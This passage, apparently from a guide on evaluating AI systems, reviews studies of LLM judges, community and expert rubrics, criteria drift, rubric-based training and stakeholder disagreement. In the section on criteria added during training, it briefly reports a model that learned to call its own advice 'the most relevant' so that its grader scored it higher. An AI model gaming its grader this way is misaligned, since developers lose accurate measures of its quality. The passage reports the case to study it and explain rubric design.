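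The judge could make all these mistakes and still agree on most final verdicts, because a drum must pass every criterion to be accepted. If a drum has five faults, the judge needs to detect only one to reject it. For the Mridangam, it agreed with 84 per cent of the final verdicts, but on six of the nine criteria it did worse than giving the same answer every time would have. A developer who used its criterion scores to decide what to fix could easily fail to fix the straps.

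The researchers' labels are also open to dispute. A second researcher, who had not attended the workshops, applied the same rubrics by hand. The two agreed on 88 to 100 per cent of final verdicts for five objects but only 64 per cent for the guide cane, which is less than GPT-4o's 84 per cent. One disagreement arose because the rubric required the cane to have white "sections", which the second researcher took to mean at least two. Another was over "heavy embellishments" on a saree. Workshop participants had accepted a decorated gold border, but the rubric didn't mention this. The person who had run the workshop still remembered part of the definition that was missing from the rubric, so neither a colleague nor a model could apply it.

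*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a checklist for people who use LLM judges, would have revealed some of these problems. Its 45 questions cover a judge's context, criteria, development, set-up and evaluation, including which baselines the evaluators compared it with, whether they reported results that are not aggregated, and what the criteria miss. Always giving the same answer is about the simplest baseline, and anyone can calculate how well it does from the human labels.

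Newer models are likely to be better than GPT-4o at reading images, so the scores above apply to GPT-4o and not to LLM judges in general. Anyone using a newer judge would need to make the same comparison with the base rate to interpret its scores.

### Health questions in three Indian languages

Johnson and colleagues could write criteria about straps and borders because each rubric covered one object. An evaluator of a health chatbot needs criteria that work for many questions. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) developed the Samiksha evaluation for this purpose in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam.

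The researchers began with five civil society organisations that work on health with communities in India. Four had already launched a chatbot. The researchers had planned to ask for typical questions and ideal answers, but soon switched to open conversations. The organisations had time for a few hour-long sessions, but not to write answers or apply a detailed rubric, and they received no payment.

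The researchers identified 15 recurring topics in their interview notes and combined them into eight themes, such as maternal health and care for older people. Fifteen paid data workers, five native speakers of each language, then wrote 810 questions on these themes and a catch-all category. They drew on their own lives, and some of their questions are unlikely to appear in a translated medical exam. One worker asked whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children. Another asked what to do when older women at home say to breastfeed straight after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it.

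The researchers' examples influenced some of the questions. After reading one about snakebites, several workers asked about rat bites. The team also had workers adapt 260 questions from a real chatbot's logs into each language, but left them out of the scoring. Many of these questions made sense only as part of a longer conversation, or mentioned medicines and government schemes that were hard to translate.

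### How the rubric lost local detail

The organisations had clear ideas about a good answer. It should start by asking for missing details, use familiar language, reassure people without giving orders, and take account of their families and social circumstances. The researchers condensed this advice into four criteria:

- clarity and fluency;
- helpfulness and relevance;
- accuracy, as far as a non-expert can tell;
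- completeness and conciseness.

These criteria would fit almost any chatbot. They no longer include asking for missing details, because the test allows only one reply to each question, and neither reassurance nor family circumstances has its own criterion. An answer that tells a woman to ignore her mother-in-law could score well on all four criteria if it is clear, relevant, correct and complete. Native speakers may well have marked such an answer down as unhelpful, but the rubric doesn't require this. The community therefore influenced the questions much more than the written criteria.

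Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, scored answers from Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Sarvam-M, a model from an Indian company. They marked each criterion "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and recorded a spoken explanation. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M also scored the same answers.

The judges gave nearly everything close to full marks, while the human scores were lower and more varied. Hamna and colleagues found a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of about 0.27 for people and 0.07 for the judges. Answer by answer, each judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement in ordering and 0 is none. The two judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other. The judges and people disagreed most on helpfulness, where the correlation was 0.09 for GPT-4o and 0.02 for Sarvam-M.

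On average scores, people and AI judges broadly agreed that Qwen3 was best, with Sarvam-M close behind and Llama last. But when answers were compared in pairs, people preferred Qwen3 and GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. An organisation relying on GPT-4o's comparisons would have picked the chatbot that people liked less. The researchers had included Sarvam-M as a judge partly to see whether it would favour its own answers, but it preferred Qwen3, as people did.

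The low correlations don't all reflect poor judgement by the models. If a judge gives almost every answer full marks, its scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Hamna and colleagues take the wider spread of human scores as a sign that people noticed more, but random disagreement would also produce a wide spread. An evaluator could distinguish these explanations by having several people rate each answer and checking how often they agree. The data workers also found accuracy hard to rate, so their scores are a weak standard for that criterion.

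Hamna and colleagues propose having judges rank large numbers of answers and people check the most important or risky ones. This would save money, but it depends on people also finding the answers that judges score low to be poor, and a correlation of 0.13 gives little reason to expect that.

### Criteria written by experts

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, scores answers in 5,000 health conversations using 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. Each conversation has its own list, so a criterion can require a particular warning or a correct dose, which Samiksha's four general criteria can't do.

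Physicians can judge accuracy, the criterion that Samiksha's data workers found hardest. They are less likely to know which answers a family in rural Karnataka could act on, or which questions people are too embarrassed to ask a doctor. A combined method could have community members supply the questions and practical requirements, and physicians add medical criteria. Hamna and colleagues also conclude that accuracy and safety need a separate rubric for experts.

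Writing criteria for every question takes a lot of work. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for AI agents that search the web and write long reports. It has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria. Creating them took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or over an hour per criterion, including time spent on the tasks. One expert wrote each task and its criteria, a second reviewed them until both were satisfied, and a third made final changes. "Expert" here means someone with a strong background in science or engineering and skill in designing tests, not a specialist in the topic, though people worked only on subjects they knew.

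The criteria have weights from −5 to 5. Those of 4 or 5 are mandatory, smaller positive weights are for desirable extras, and negative weights penalise faults. The score for a task is

score = Σ(w × m) / Σ(positive w)

where w is a criterion's weight, and m is 1 if the report satisfies it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. For a negative criterion, m is 1 when the fault is present.

Suppose the library from the earlier example used this method for its enquiry assistant. An answer earns 5 points for naming a real item, 3 for giving the next step and 2 for linking to the catalogue, and loses 4 for inventing a service. An answer that names an item and gives the next step scores (5 + 3) / 10 = 0.8. If it also invents a service, it scores (5 + 3 - 4) / 10 = 0.4. Under the rule Johnson and colleagues used, both answers would fail because neither links to the catalogue.

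Weights preserve more information, but strengths can offset a serious fault. An answer that gives the next step and a link but names no real item scores 0.5, even though it misses the only mandatory criterion. Sharma and colleagues warn that a score of 60 per cent could mean either a dangerous gap or a lack of polish, so evaluators should report the mandatory criteria separately.

An answer's total rubric score may also fail to reflect its overall quality. Chen and colleagues describe a study of legal tasks in which the ranking from rubric scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the true order of quality, compared with 0.91 for direct comparisons between pairs of answers. A rubric can show which requirements an answer misses, but an evaluator who only needs to know which of two systems is better may get a more reliable result by asking experts to compare the systems' answers.

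### Partial credit and rewritten criteria

Sharma and colleagues compared three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) with human graders. They used a measure called macro F1, which is less easily fooled by the base rate than simple agreement. For each label, F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's uses of the label that are right) with recall (the share of the cases with that label that the judge finds):

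F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. For the images of braille notetakers, always answering "inappropriate" gives a macro F1 of 0.48, and GPT-4o's verdicts give about 0.63. GPT-4o therefore scores higher than the constant answer on macro F1, although it scored lower on simple agreement.

In the tests on research reports, the judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 when they could answer only yes or no, compared with 0.71 for HealthBench. When Sharma and colleagues added a "partially satisfied" option, their judges' scores fell to 0.53 to 0.57. Some drop was inevitable because three labels are harder to match than two. The result still suggests using yes-or-no criteria where possible, or at least defining "partially" carefully.

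The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Macro F1 rose by 0.01 to 0.03 when the experts' criteria included short examples, but fell sharply when a language model rewrote the criteria with extra explanations and examples.

| System that wrote the reports | Experts' criteria with examples | Criteria rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.760 | 0.564 |
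| OpenAI | 0.721 | 0.528 |

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If the human graders used the original wording, they and the judge were in effect applying different criteria, and the drop shows that the rewritten versions departed from what the experts meant. Either way, a team that asks a model to polish its stakeholders' criteria should have people check the new wording before using it.

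### Reversing a criterion

If a judge follows its criteria, reversing a criterion should change the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench. They left each conversation and answer unchanged and had a small model, Mistral-7B, reverse one criterion. The judge changed its verdict as expected in only 16.8 per cent of cases for answers from a Gemma model and 32.2 per cent for answers from a Llama model.

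Gemma and Llama wrote the answers, and the only judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was already old in 2026. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that evaluators usually choose as judges. Bagaria and colleagues write that limited model capacity does not explain their findings, but testing this claim would require a larger judge.

The test's design may also exaggerate the problem. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to recommend calling an ambulance, and the reversed version requires it to advise against calling one. An answer that mentions only home remedies fails both, so a faithful judge shouldn't change its verdict. If the reversed version instead requires only that the answer not recommend calling an ambulance, every answer meets exactly one of the two.

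The detailed results fit this explanation. The judge marked both versions of the criterion as unmet in 82.4 per cent of the Gemma cases and 64.7 per cent of the Llama cases. It marked both as met in only 0.8 and 3.1 per cent, respectively, which would be wrong for either kind of reversal. The researchers checked by hand that each new criterion reversed the intended meaning, but both kinds of reversal would pass that check. The judge may also have tended to answer "no".

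A second experiment avoids this difficulty. The researchers kept the criterion the same and had Mistral-7B write one answer that met it and one that did not. Across 493 pairs, the judge got both answers right 37.7 per cent of the time and both wrong 17.8 per cent of the time. In the rest, it gave both answers the same verdict, so it got one right. In total, 60 per cent of its individual verdicts were correct, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Mistral-7B may have written some poor examples despite a manual check, but this is stronger evidence that the judge often failed to apply its criteria.

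Bagaria and colleagues also trained a program to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria, without the answers. It did much better than chance, averaging 80 to 88 per cent correct across the two verdicts. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, and even a perfect judge would fail more answers on those, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the judge ignored the answers.

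Larger judges can have these problems too. In a 2026 study, Chen and colleagues found that judges' verdicts changed with the wording of a criterion even when its meaning stayed the same. A list of criteria can also lead a judge to overlook faults the list doesn't cover.

Evaluators can test their own judge before relying on it. The rail operator could take 50 chatbot replies that cite evidence from an application form, delete the evidence, and see whether the judge's verdict on the evidence criterion changes from "yes" to "no". Deletion avoids the ambiguity of a reversed criterion, because a reply without evidence can't meet a criterion that requires it. The operator would also need people to label a sample of ordinary replies, since a judge can pass this test and still accept plausible evidence that isn't on the form.

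## Criteria that change when people see outputs

People often change their minds about their criteria once they start reading outputs, and a judge that applies the old criteria correctly will then give the wrong scores. This is a problem for any plan to define success first, because people need criteria to grade outputs but learn what their criteria are by grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called these changes "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, having observed them while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks that agree with their own judgement.

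### EvalGen

The user starts with a prompt and a batch of outputs. EvalGen then works in four steps:

- GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to.
- For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks that pass or fail an output. A check may be a short program, which suits a word limit, or an instruction to a language model, which suits tone.
- While the checks run, the user marks outputs as good or bad.
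- For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with the user's marks, and reports how closely the whole set agrees.

Nine people who build products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each. The task was to extract and describe up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, excluding hashtags. Seven participants began with criteria and two began by grading. One of the seven later said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

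Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's outputs, they wanted to require this only of most names. One of these two also mentioned twice that they had marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't believe it was bad.

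Some differences in what participants meant by a criterion emerged only during grading. All nine had a criterion against hashtags. One took it to mean that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" as long as the symbol was gone. Both got the same check, which looked only for the symbol, so it matched only the second participant's grades. When asked whether the checks agreed with their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

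The researchers chose the task, although three participants changed the prompt. People probably have vaguer criteria for someone else's tweets than for their own work, so the study may overstate how much a pharmacist's criteria for drug advice would change.

### Coverage and false failures

Shankar and colleagues also compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that writes both the criteria and the checks without asking anyone. They used two measures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check rejects. The false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that at least one check rejects. Alignment combines them as a harmonic mean:

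alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − FFR) / (coverage + (1 − FFR))

One task was to summarise 84 conversations between doctors and patients without personal details. The other was to write descriptions of 100 products.

| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Product: EvalGen | Product: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
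| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

For EvalGen on the product task, the formula gives 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 0.66, which matches the table. The paper's main text instead describes alignment as the harmonic mean of coverage and the false failure rate itself. That would give 0.51 and would raise a tool's score for rejecting good outputs, so the appendix version, used here, must be the right one.

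In the product task, EvalGen's checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions but also rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones, so a developer who discarded everything that failed would lose about two in every five good descriptions. Alignment can also mislead when reported alone. On the medical task, both tools' alignment was slightly below the 50 per cent that tossing a coin would give. Their checks were still clearly better than a coin, because they rejected bad summaries more than three times as often as good ones.

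EvalGen needed only 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE had grades for every output. However, the researchers wrote EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of the researchers had graded the outputs, so the criteria were likely to fit the grades. The comparison suggests that having a person choose the criteria helps. It does not measure the effect of drift, because the researchers settled the criteria before running the tool.

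### Refinement or overfitting

When people change their criteria after seeing outputs, they may be learning what they want, or they may be reacting to the few examples in front of them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) raised this question in a study based on outputs from August 2024. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. For each of three prompts, they read the prompt and wrote criteria for about 10 minutes, then spent about 15 minutes reading three outputs and revising or adding criteria. Five language models went through the same two phases.

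Before seeing any outputs, the experts based their criteria on professional knowledge. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to contain less than 20 per cent of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10 per cent for fibre. Lay users asked for plain language and a clear layout. The models' criteria mostly restated the prompt.

The outputs prompted some useful new criteria. After one output recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, she added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling. But all three groups also began to write criteria about features the outputs already had. Before seeing the outputs, the dietitians had written no criteria about formatting or how understandable the answer was. Afterwards, they averaged 1.4 criteria about formatting and 4.2 about understandability.

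These numbers show what people added or revised but are less informative about what they dropped. Before seeing the outputs, the dietitians averaged 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions. Afterwards they averaged 0.6, but that figure counts only new or revised criteria, so it leaves out any original criteria they were still satisfied with.

Criteria that people add after seeing outputs may fit those particular outputs too closely. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data too closely and does badly on new data. One teacher, after reading a long explanation of quadratic equations, added the criterion that the answer should not describe the role of the discriminant, the part of the formula that shows how many solutions there are. That could be a sound principle for beginners or a reaction to one wordy answer.

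The study can't distinguish these explanations, because everyone saw the same three outputs for each prompt. Researchers could give half the dietitians a different set. Criteria that both halves added would be more likely to reflect good dietary advice than criteria that only one half added, which would be more likely to reflect the particular outputs that half saw. A third group could spend the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing any outputs, to show how many additions come from having more time.

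Based on these findings, Szymanski and colleagues propose a staged workflow. Experts write criteria before seeing outputs and, if there is money, return later to look for errors and omissions. Lay users contribute during usability testing, when they will be reading outputs anyway. Language models check that the criteria cover the prompt and help people word them precisely, but don't derive criteria from outputs. One model's criteria, for example, required an answer to explain the glycaemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted it to avoid. Nobody has yet tested the workflow, or whether criteria written at different stages lead to more reliable scores.

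### Whether criteria settle

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have stopped the participants' criteria from drifting in their study, because participants were adapting them to the model's behaviour. They compare grading to deciding court cases, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier rulings did not answer.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the earlier study, found that criteria were more stable. It introduced Attune, a tool in which a language model compares records in pairs and derives scoring criteria from the differences. Eight experts in fields such as medicine, law and teaching each used it for 35 to 40 minutes. They checked the criteria near the start, adding one or two or deleting up to three, and rarely returned to them. An emergency surgeon, for instance, added the patient's age after noticing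 that blood loss is more dangerous for children.

Criteria drawn from the whole set of records may need fewer corrections than criteria drawn from a prompt. But the experts often wanted to edit a criterion's definition and the interface didn't let them, so several experts deleted criteria and added them again with new definitions. They also spent most of the remaining time changing how the criteria combined into a score. The surgeon said that altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. Adjusting the score for this affects who gets treated first, even if the list of criteria stays the same.

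### Experts and a judge's scores

In both studies, each person used the tool for at most 40 minutes. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) followed a team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 as it built a chatbot to advise university lecturers on teaching. One researcher joined the team and observed its work for 70.8 hours.

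The three developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice, but found them too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts first made the wording more descriptive, then saw the chatbot's answers alongside scores from an LLM judge. When they disagreed with a score, they clarified the criterion, adjusted its scale or added guidance about context. They made only minor changes because they couldn't rerun the judge to see whether an edit had worked. Talking to the chatbot afterwards led to no major changes either.

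With these edits, the experts were mainly trying to get the judge to apply their criteria as they already meant them, whereas the EvalGen participants who changed "all" proper nouns to "most" had changed what they counted as good. An evaluator should record which kind of change was made, because only a change in what counts as good needs to go back to stakeholders.

The experts also had trouble sticking to the task, which was to decide whether the criteria were right, and kept evaluating the chatbot instead. One said, "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing". Some wanted more time, or to see the criteria in advance. One suggested editing the criteria live and watching the scores change. This might have allowed larger revisions, but it could also tempt people to adjust a criterion until the judge gives the score they expect.

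The team later asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but the work was too tedious. The experts had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a reason. The developers took over, believing they now knew roughly how the experts would judge. The experts complained most clearly of fatigue in another task, where they typed replies to a simulated lecturer to produce example conversations. One expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time because the problems became repetitive. A plan that relies on experts to regrade outputs after every revision therefore needs a realistic estimate of how much grading they will do.

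The developers also changed the criteria in response to results. If most scores on a criterion were perfect, they considered it less important and tried another that might distinguish their chatbot from a standard GPT model. This is a reasonable way to find differences, but a criterion that both systems meet may still be essential. A team that picks criteria this way can also unintentionally select those on which its own system wins.

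### Criteria added during training

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model can learn to exploit gaps in a fixed rubric. In one earlier study, a model learned to call its own advice "the most relevant", which often led the grader to rate it that way.

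In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tried to fill gaps in the rubric as they appeared during training. For each question, they paired eight answers from the model in training with eight from an earlier version. A second language model listed the differences within each pair, turned those the rubric didn't cover into new weighted criteria, and removed duplicates. This added about eight criteria per question, and the grader scored the answers on the old and new criteria together.

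The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, in several ways. The rubric scores below come from separate test questions with fixed criteria written by people. AlpacaEval is a public benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers.

| Criteria used in training | Rubric score, general questions | Rubric score, science and mathematics | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0% |
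| Written by people, fixed | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4% |
| The same, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1% |
| The same, plus criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0% |

Adding criteria helped, but most of the gain in rubric scores came from adding any criteria at all, and drawing them from comparisons of pairs contributed little. The large rise in AlpacaEval wins is probably partly due to longer answers, since the win rate corrected for length rises only from 28.0 per cent with fixed criteria to 30.4 per cent with criteria from pairs.

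No person approved the added criteria, and the second model had to base each one on an answer it had seen. A model might overfit to outputs this way, as Szymanski and colleagues warned in their study of staged workflows. Rezaei and colleagues guarded against this by changing the criteria only in training. If they had also added the new criteria to the test, a higher score might have shown only that the model met standards derived from its own answers.

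### Looking at outputs before defining terms

The simplest remedy is to have people read some outputs before anyone writes a definition. This reveals the faults and ambiguities that the EvalGen participants found only while grading. But the outputs can also anchor people's judgments, as a definition can when workshop participants see it too early. One compromise is to first ask stakeholders what they need and write that down, then show them outputs from several systems so that the standard isn't based on one system's tendencies.

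A first round of 20 outputs will probably miss rare faults. A fault in 5 per cent of outputs has a 64 per cent chance of appearing among the 20, and a fault in 1 per cent has only an 18 per cent chance. Evaluators could borrow the saturation check from medical interviews, reading outputs in batches and counting the new criteria that come up in each. For rare but dangerous faults, they would do better to ask experts what could go wrong than to wait for an example.

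### Dated versions and regrading

Once criteria change, old and new scores are no longer comparable. Suppose the rail operator's markers pass 280 of 400 chatbot explanations (70 per cent) in January. The operator then changes the definition of evidence so that a reader must be able to check it against the original application form, not just a summary. In April, 264 of 400 explanations from an updated chatbot pass (66 per cent), and a manager concludes that the chatbot has got worse. The markers then regrade January's explanations under the new definition.

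| | Version 1 of the criteria | Version 2 of the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| January's chatbot | 280 of 400 (70%) | 232 of 400 (58%) |
| April's chatbot | Not scored | 264 of 400 (66%) |

Scored against the same criteria, the chatbot improved by eight percentage points. The manager could see this only because the operator had kept January's replies and recorded which version of the criteria was used for each score. A useful record would also include the date of each change to the criteria, the reason, who asked for it and the output that prompted it.

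If an LLM judge does the scoring, the record should include the model and its exact instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell a change in a system from a change in its judge. In one test, the judge model stays the same, but new instructions tell it to be strict and to choose the lower of two neighbouring scores when in doubt. Someone who saw only the scores might think the system had got worse. Regrading with a judge works only if the judge responds to the new wording, and the small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested often did not.

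People's grades vary even when their criteria don't. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among other ideas written by AI. The reliability of the overall rating was only moderate (0.59, where 1 is perfect). A person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points on a scale of 0 to 10 before anyone could be confident that the change was more than noise. Yet the researchers gave roughly the same weight to originality, clarity and other qualities both times.

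Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI system to the first ratings and used it to select new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged idea's score had risen by 0.44, so the apparent gain disappeared once they adjusted for that rise. They take the rise as evidence that standards had moved. However, its confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the study is stronger evidence of inconsistent ratings than of a general shift. Either way, their remedy of repeating some items takes little work. The rail operator could mix 40 replies that the markers have already graded under version 2 into the next batch, without telling them, and count how many verdicts change.

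### When to fix the criteria

The case for setting criteria in advance is strongest when someone has a stake in the result. A supplier that can revise the criteria after seeing the scores can nearly always find a version that its product passes. Buyers can also lower their standards without noticing. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns might have corrected a rule that was stricter than the task required, or it might have excused a model that couldn't follow it. Asking for the reason can help show which. "Readers won't mind an occasional common noun" is about what users need, whereas "it never gets them all right" is about what the system can do.

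Szymanski and colleagues, in their study of staged workflows, cite the advice that teachers should write a rubric before reading students' work. Shankar and colleagues also use teaching as an example, but point out that teachers often update their rubrics as they mark and then regrade. A teacher can write a rubric first and revise it while marking, as long as they grade every student with the final version.

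People evaluating an AI system can likewise revise their criteria after seeing one set of outputs, then keep them unchanged for a final test on new ones. Legal requirements, safety limits and professional thresholds, such as the dietitian's limit on sugar, should be in place before anyone reads an output, and should change only for reasons unrelated to the system's performance. Criteria for layout, tone and level of detail can wait until people have seen examples. The final test needs new outputs because people may have fitted their criteria to the earlier ones, and developers may have corrected the specific faults those outputs revealed.

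People may still notice a new kind of fault during the final test. If the fault is dangerous, the organisation should delay the launch whatever the score. Otherwise, it can report the fault next to the score and add a criterion to the next version, which it must then test on another fresh set.

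## Disagreement over criteria and who decides

Two groups often want different criteria at the same time. Dated versions of a rubric show how criteria have changed, but they don't help resolve this kind of disagreement. People in the erasure workshops disputed the boundaries of the definition, and in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, participants disagreed on a third of the images. How evaluators handle disagreement can change which system ranks best. They can drop the contested criteria, follow the majority, weight failures by severity, ask people to deliberate, or report a separate score for each group.

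### Two assistants and two definitions

Suppose the library is choosing between two enquiry assistants, A and B. Everyone it consults agrees that a useful answer must name a service the library really has. Of those consulted, 60 per cent also want the answer to give the next step, such as an opening time. The other 40 per cent, many of whom are still learning English, want plain language instead.

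The library scores 100 answers from each assistant. Assistant A names a real service in 88 answers and assistant B in 70. Under the majority's definition, 80 per cent of A's answers pass and 65 per cent of B's. Under the minority's, only 40 per cent of A's answers pass, and B's figure is still 65 per cent.

| Rule | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the majority's definition | 80% | 65% | A |
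| Keep only the criterion everyone shares | 88% | 70% | A |
| Average the two scores, weighted by group size | 64% | 65% | B |
| Use the score of the worst-served group | 40% | 65% | B |
| Require everything that either group wants | At most 40% | At least 60% | B |

The weighted average for A is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64. The last row gives limits because the library would have to rescore the answers to get exact figures. At most 40 per cent of A's answers can satisfy both groups, because only 40 per cent satisfy the minority. B has 65 passes under each definition, or 130 in total, spread over the 70 answers that name a real service, so at least 60 of those answers must have passed under both definitions.

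**Following the majority** hides how badly the minority fares. A would still rank first if only 10 per cent of its answers, rather than 40, had met the minority's definition.

**Dropping contested criteria** makes the test easier, so both assistants' scores rise, and the results don't show that plain language was an issue. This is reasonable when people would accept either version of a feature, as with the reflective tape on a guide cane. It is harder to justify when one group can't use the product without the feature.

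The result of averaging depends heavily on who takes part. If the library consulted 25 people, 15 of them wanted the next step. Replacing one of the other ten with someone who wanted it would raise the majority's share to 64 per cent and A's average to 65.6, which would put A just ahead of B and reverse the ranking.

**Using the worst-served group's score** avoids this problem but ignores how many people are in the group. If the minority were 3 per cent of users, B would still score higher, even though A would suit the other 97 per cent better. A very small group's score may also depend on a definition that only two or three people supplied.

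**Weighting by severity** counts more harmful failures more heavily. Suppose 60 of every 100 enquiries come from the majority and 40 from the minority, and both groups ask similar questions. A fails 12 people in the majority and 24 in the minority, while B fails 21 and 14. If a bad answer means an extra telephone call for someone in the majority but a missed housing deadline for someone in the minority, the library might count one missed deadline as three calls. A's total is then 12 + 3 × 24 = 84, and B's is 21 + 3 × 14 = 63. A would do better only if a failure in the minority counted for less than 0.9 of a failure in the majority, so the exact weight hardly matters here. It would matter in a closer case, and readers who saw only the totals would not know that someone had chosen the weight.

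**Deliberation** may change how stakeholders define success. Its supporters object to adding up people's preferences because people revise what they want as they learn from one another. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, one of whom had built a system for allocating resources. Participants in that project compared options in pairs, and by the end many had very different priorities. For example, someone who first wanted resources close to home might start to wonder about poverty rates elsewhere.

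In the library's case, the people who wanted the next step might accept plain language as a further requirement once they heard who needed it. The library would then use the definition in the last row of the table. But the agreement could also mean that the quieter participants gave in, and the thousands of people who later use the assistant won't have heard the discussion. The library could record each person's view privately before and after the meeting, and report how many changed their minds.

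**Separate scores** reveal the most, since "80 and 40" and "65 and 65" show the trade-off directly. But to choose an assistant, the head of the library still has to apply one of the other rules, perhaps without telling anyone. Separate scores also work only if the evaluator groups people by which side of the disagreement they are on. Suppose the library reported scores by age, and 60 per cent of both younger and older users wanted the next step. A would average 64 in each age group and B 65, so the report would not show the disagreement.

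### How definitions of fairness differ

Most evidence on whether social groups mean different things by the same word concerns fairness. More than 100 American school districts ask families to rank schools and use an algorithm to match pupils to places. *Algorithmic School Assignment, Neoliberalism, and the Meaning of Fairness*, a conference paper from August 2026, draws on surveys and interviews with parents in San Francisco. The parents differed both in how fair they thought the process was and in what they meant by fairness, and race, class and geography shaped their perceptions.

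A survey that asked these parents to rate fairness from 1 to 5 would therefore average the answers to several different questions. The paper also argues that ranking schools makes parents more likely to accept the outcome as legitimate, even though the schools still have unequal resources. If so, taking part in a process can raise people's ratings of it without improving what they get. Evaluators who consult stakeholders and then ask them whether the resulting test is fair should expect the same effect.

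People may also share a principle but disagree about whom it covers. *Laypeople’s Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) examined opinions of "affirmative" algorithms, which favour historically marginalised groups. Participants from the dominant racial group judged these as negatively as discriminatory algorithms. The researchers attribute some of the disagreement to people's different views about which groups, if any, have been historically marginalised. Nearly everyone in a workshop could approve a criterion such as "does not disadvantage marginalised applicants", and scorers could still disagree about how to apply it. Evaluators can discover such disagreements early by asking people which groups they have in mind.

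Group averages can hide disagreement within a group. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, describes a study in which preferences among three ideas of fairness (equality, equity and efficiency) varied a great deal both within and between social groups. One low-income parent therefore can't speak for all low-income parents, and an evaluator who wants separate scores would do better to group people by the definition of fairness they hold than by their demographics.

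The evaluator has to find out which definition of success each person holds, and the method of asking can influence the answer. *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* reports two years of research in two American school districts on how the format for stating preferences shapes families' participation. For instance, a form that only lets parents rank schools has no space for the view that the district should improve the worst ones. Competing definitions of fairness also often can't all be met at once, as in the COMPAS dispute. In *Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Hsiao, Roth and colleagues describe an interactive tool they built to elicit people's preferences in such cases. This is more informative than asking about each definition separately, because people can easily approve of two standards that no system could satisfy together.

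### Consulting people and giving them authority

Whoever chooses the rule for settling a disagreement has considerable power over the result, and evaluators usually keep that choice for themselves. Delgado and colleagues offer a way to describe how much of that power evaluators share. They reviewed traditions from workplace design to political theory and found four common questions: why participation is needed, what is up for discussion, who is involved, and what form participation takes. For each question, a project can consult stakeholders, include them more substantively, collaborate with them, or let them own the process. The table applies the two ends of this range to the library.

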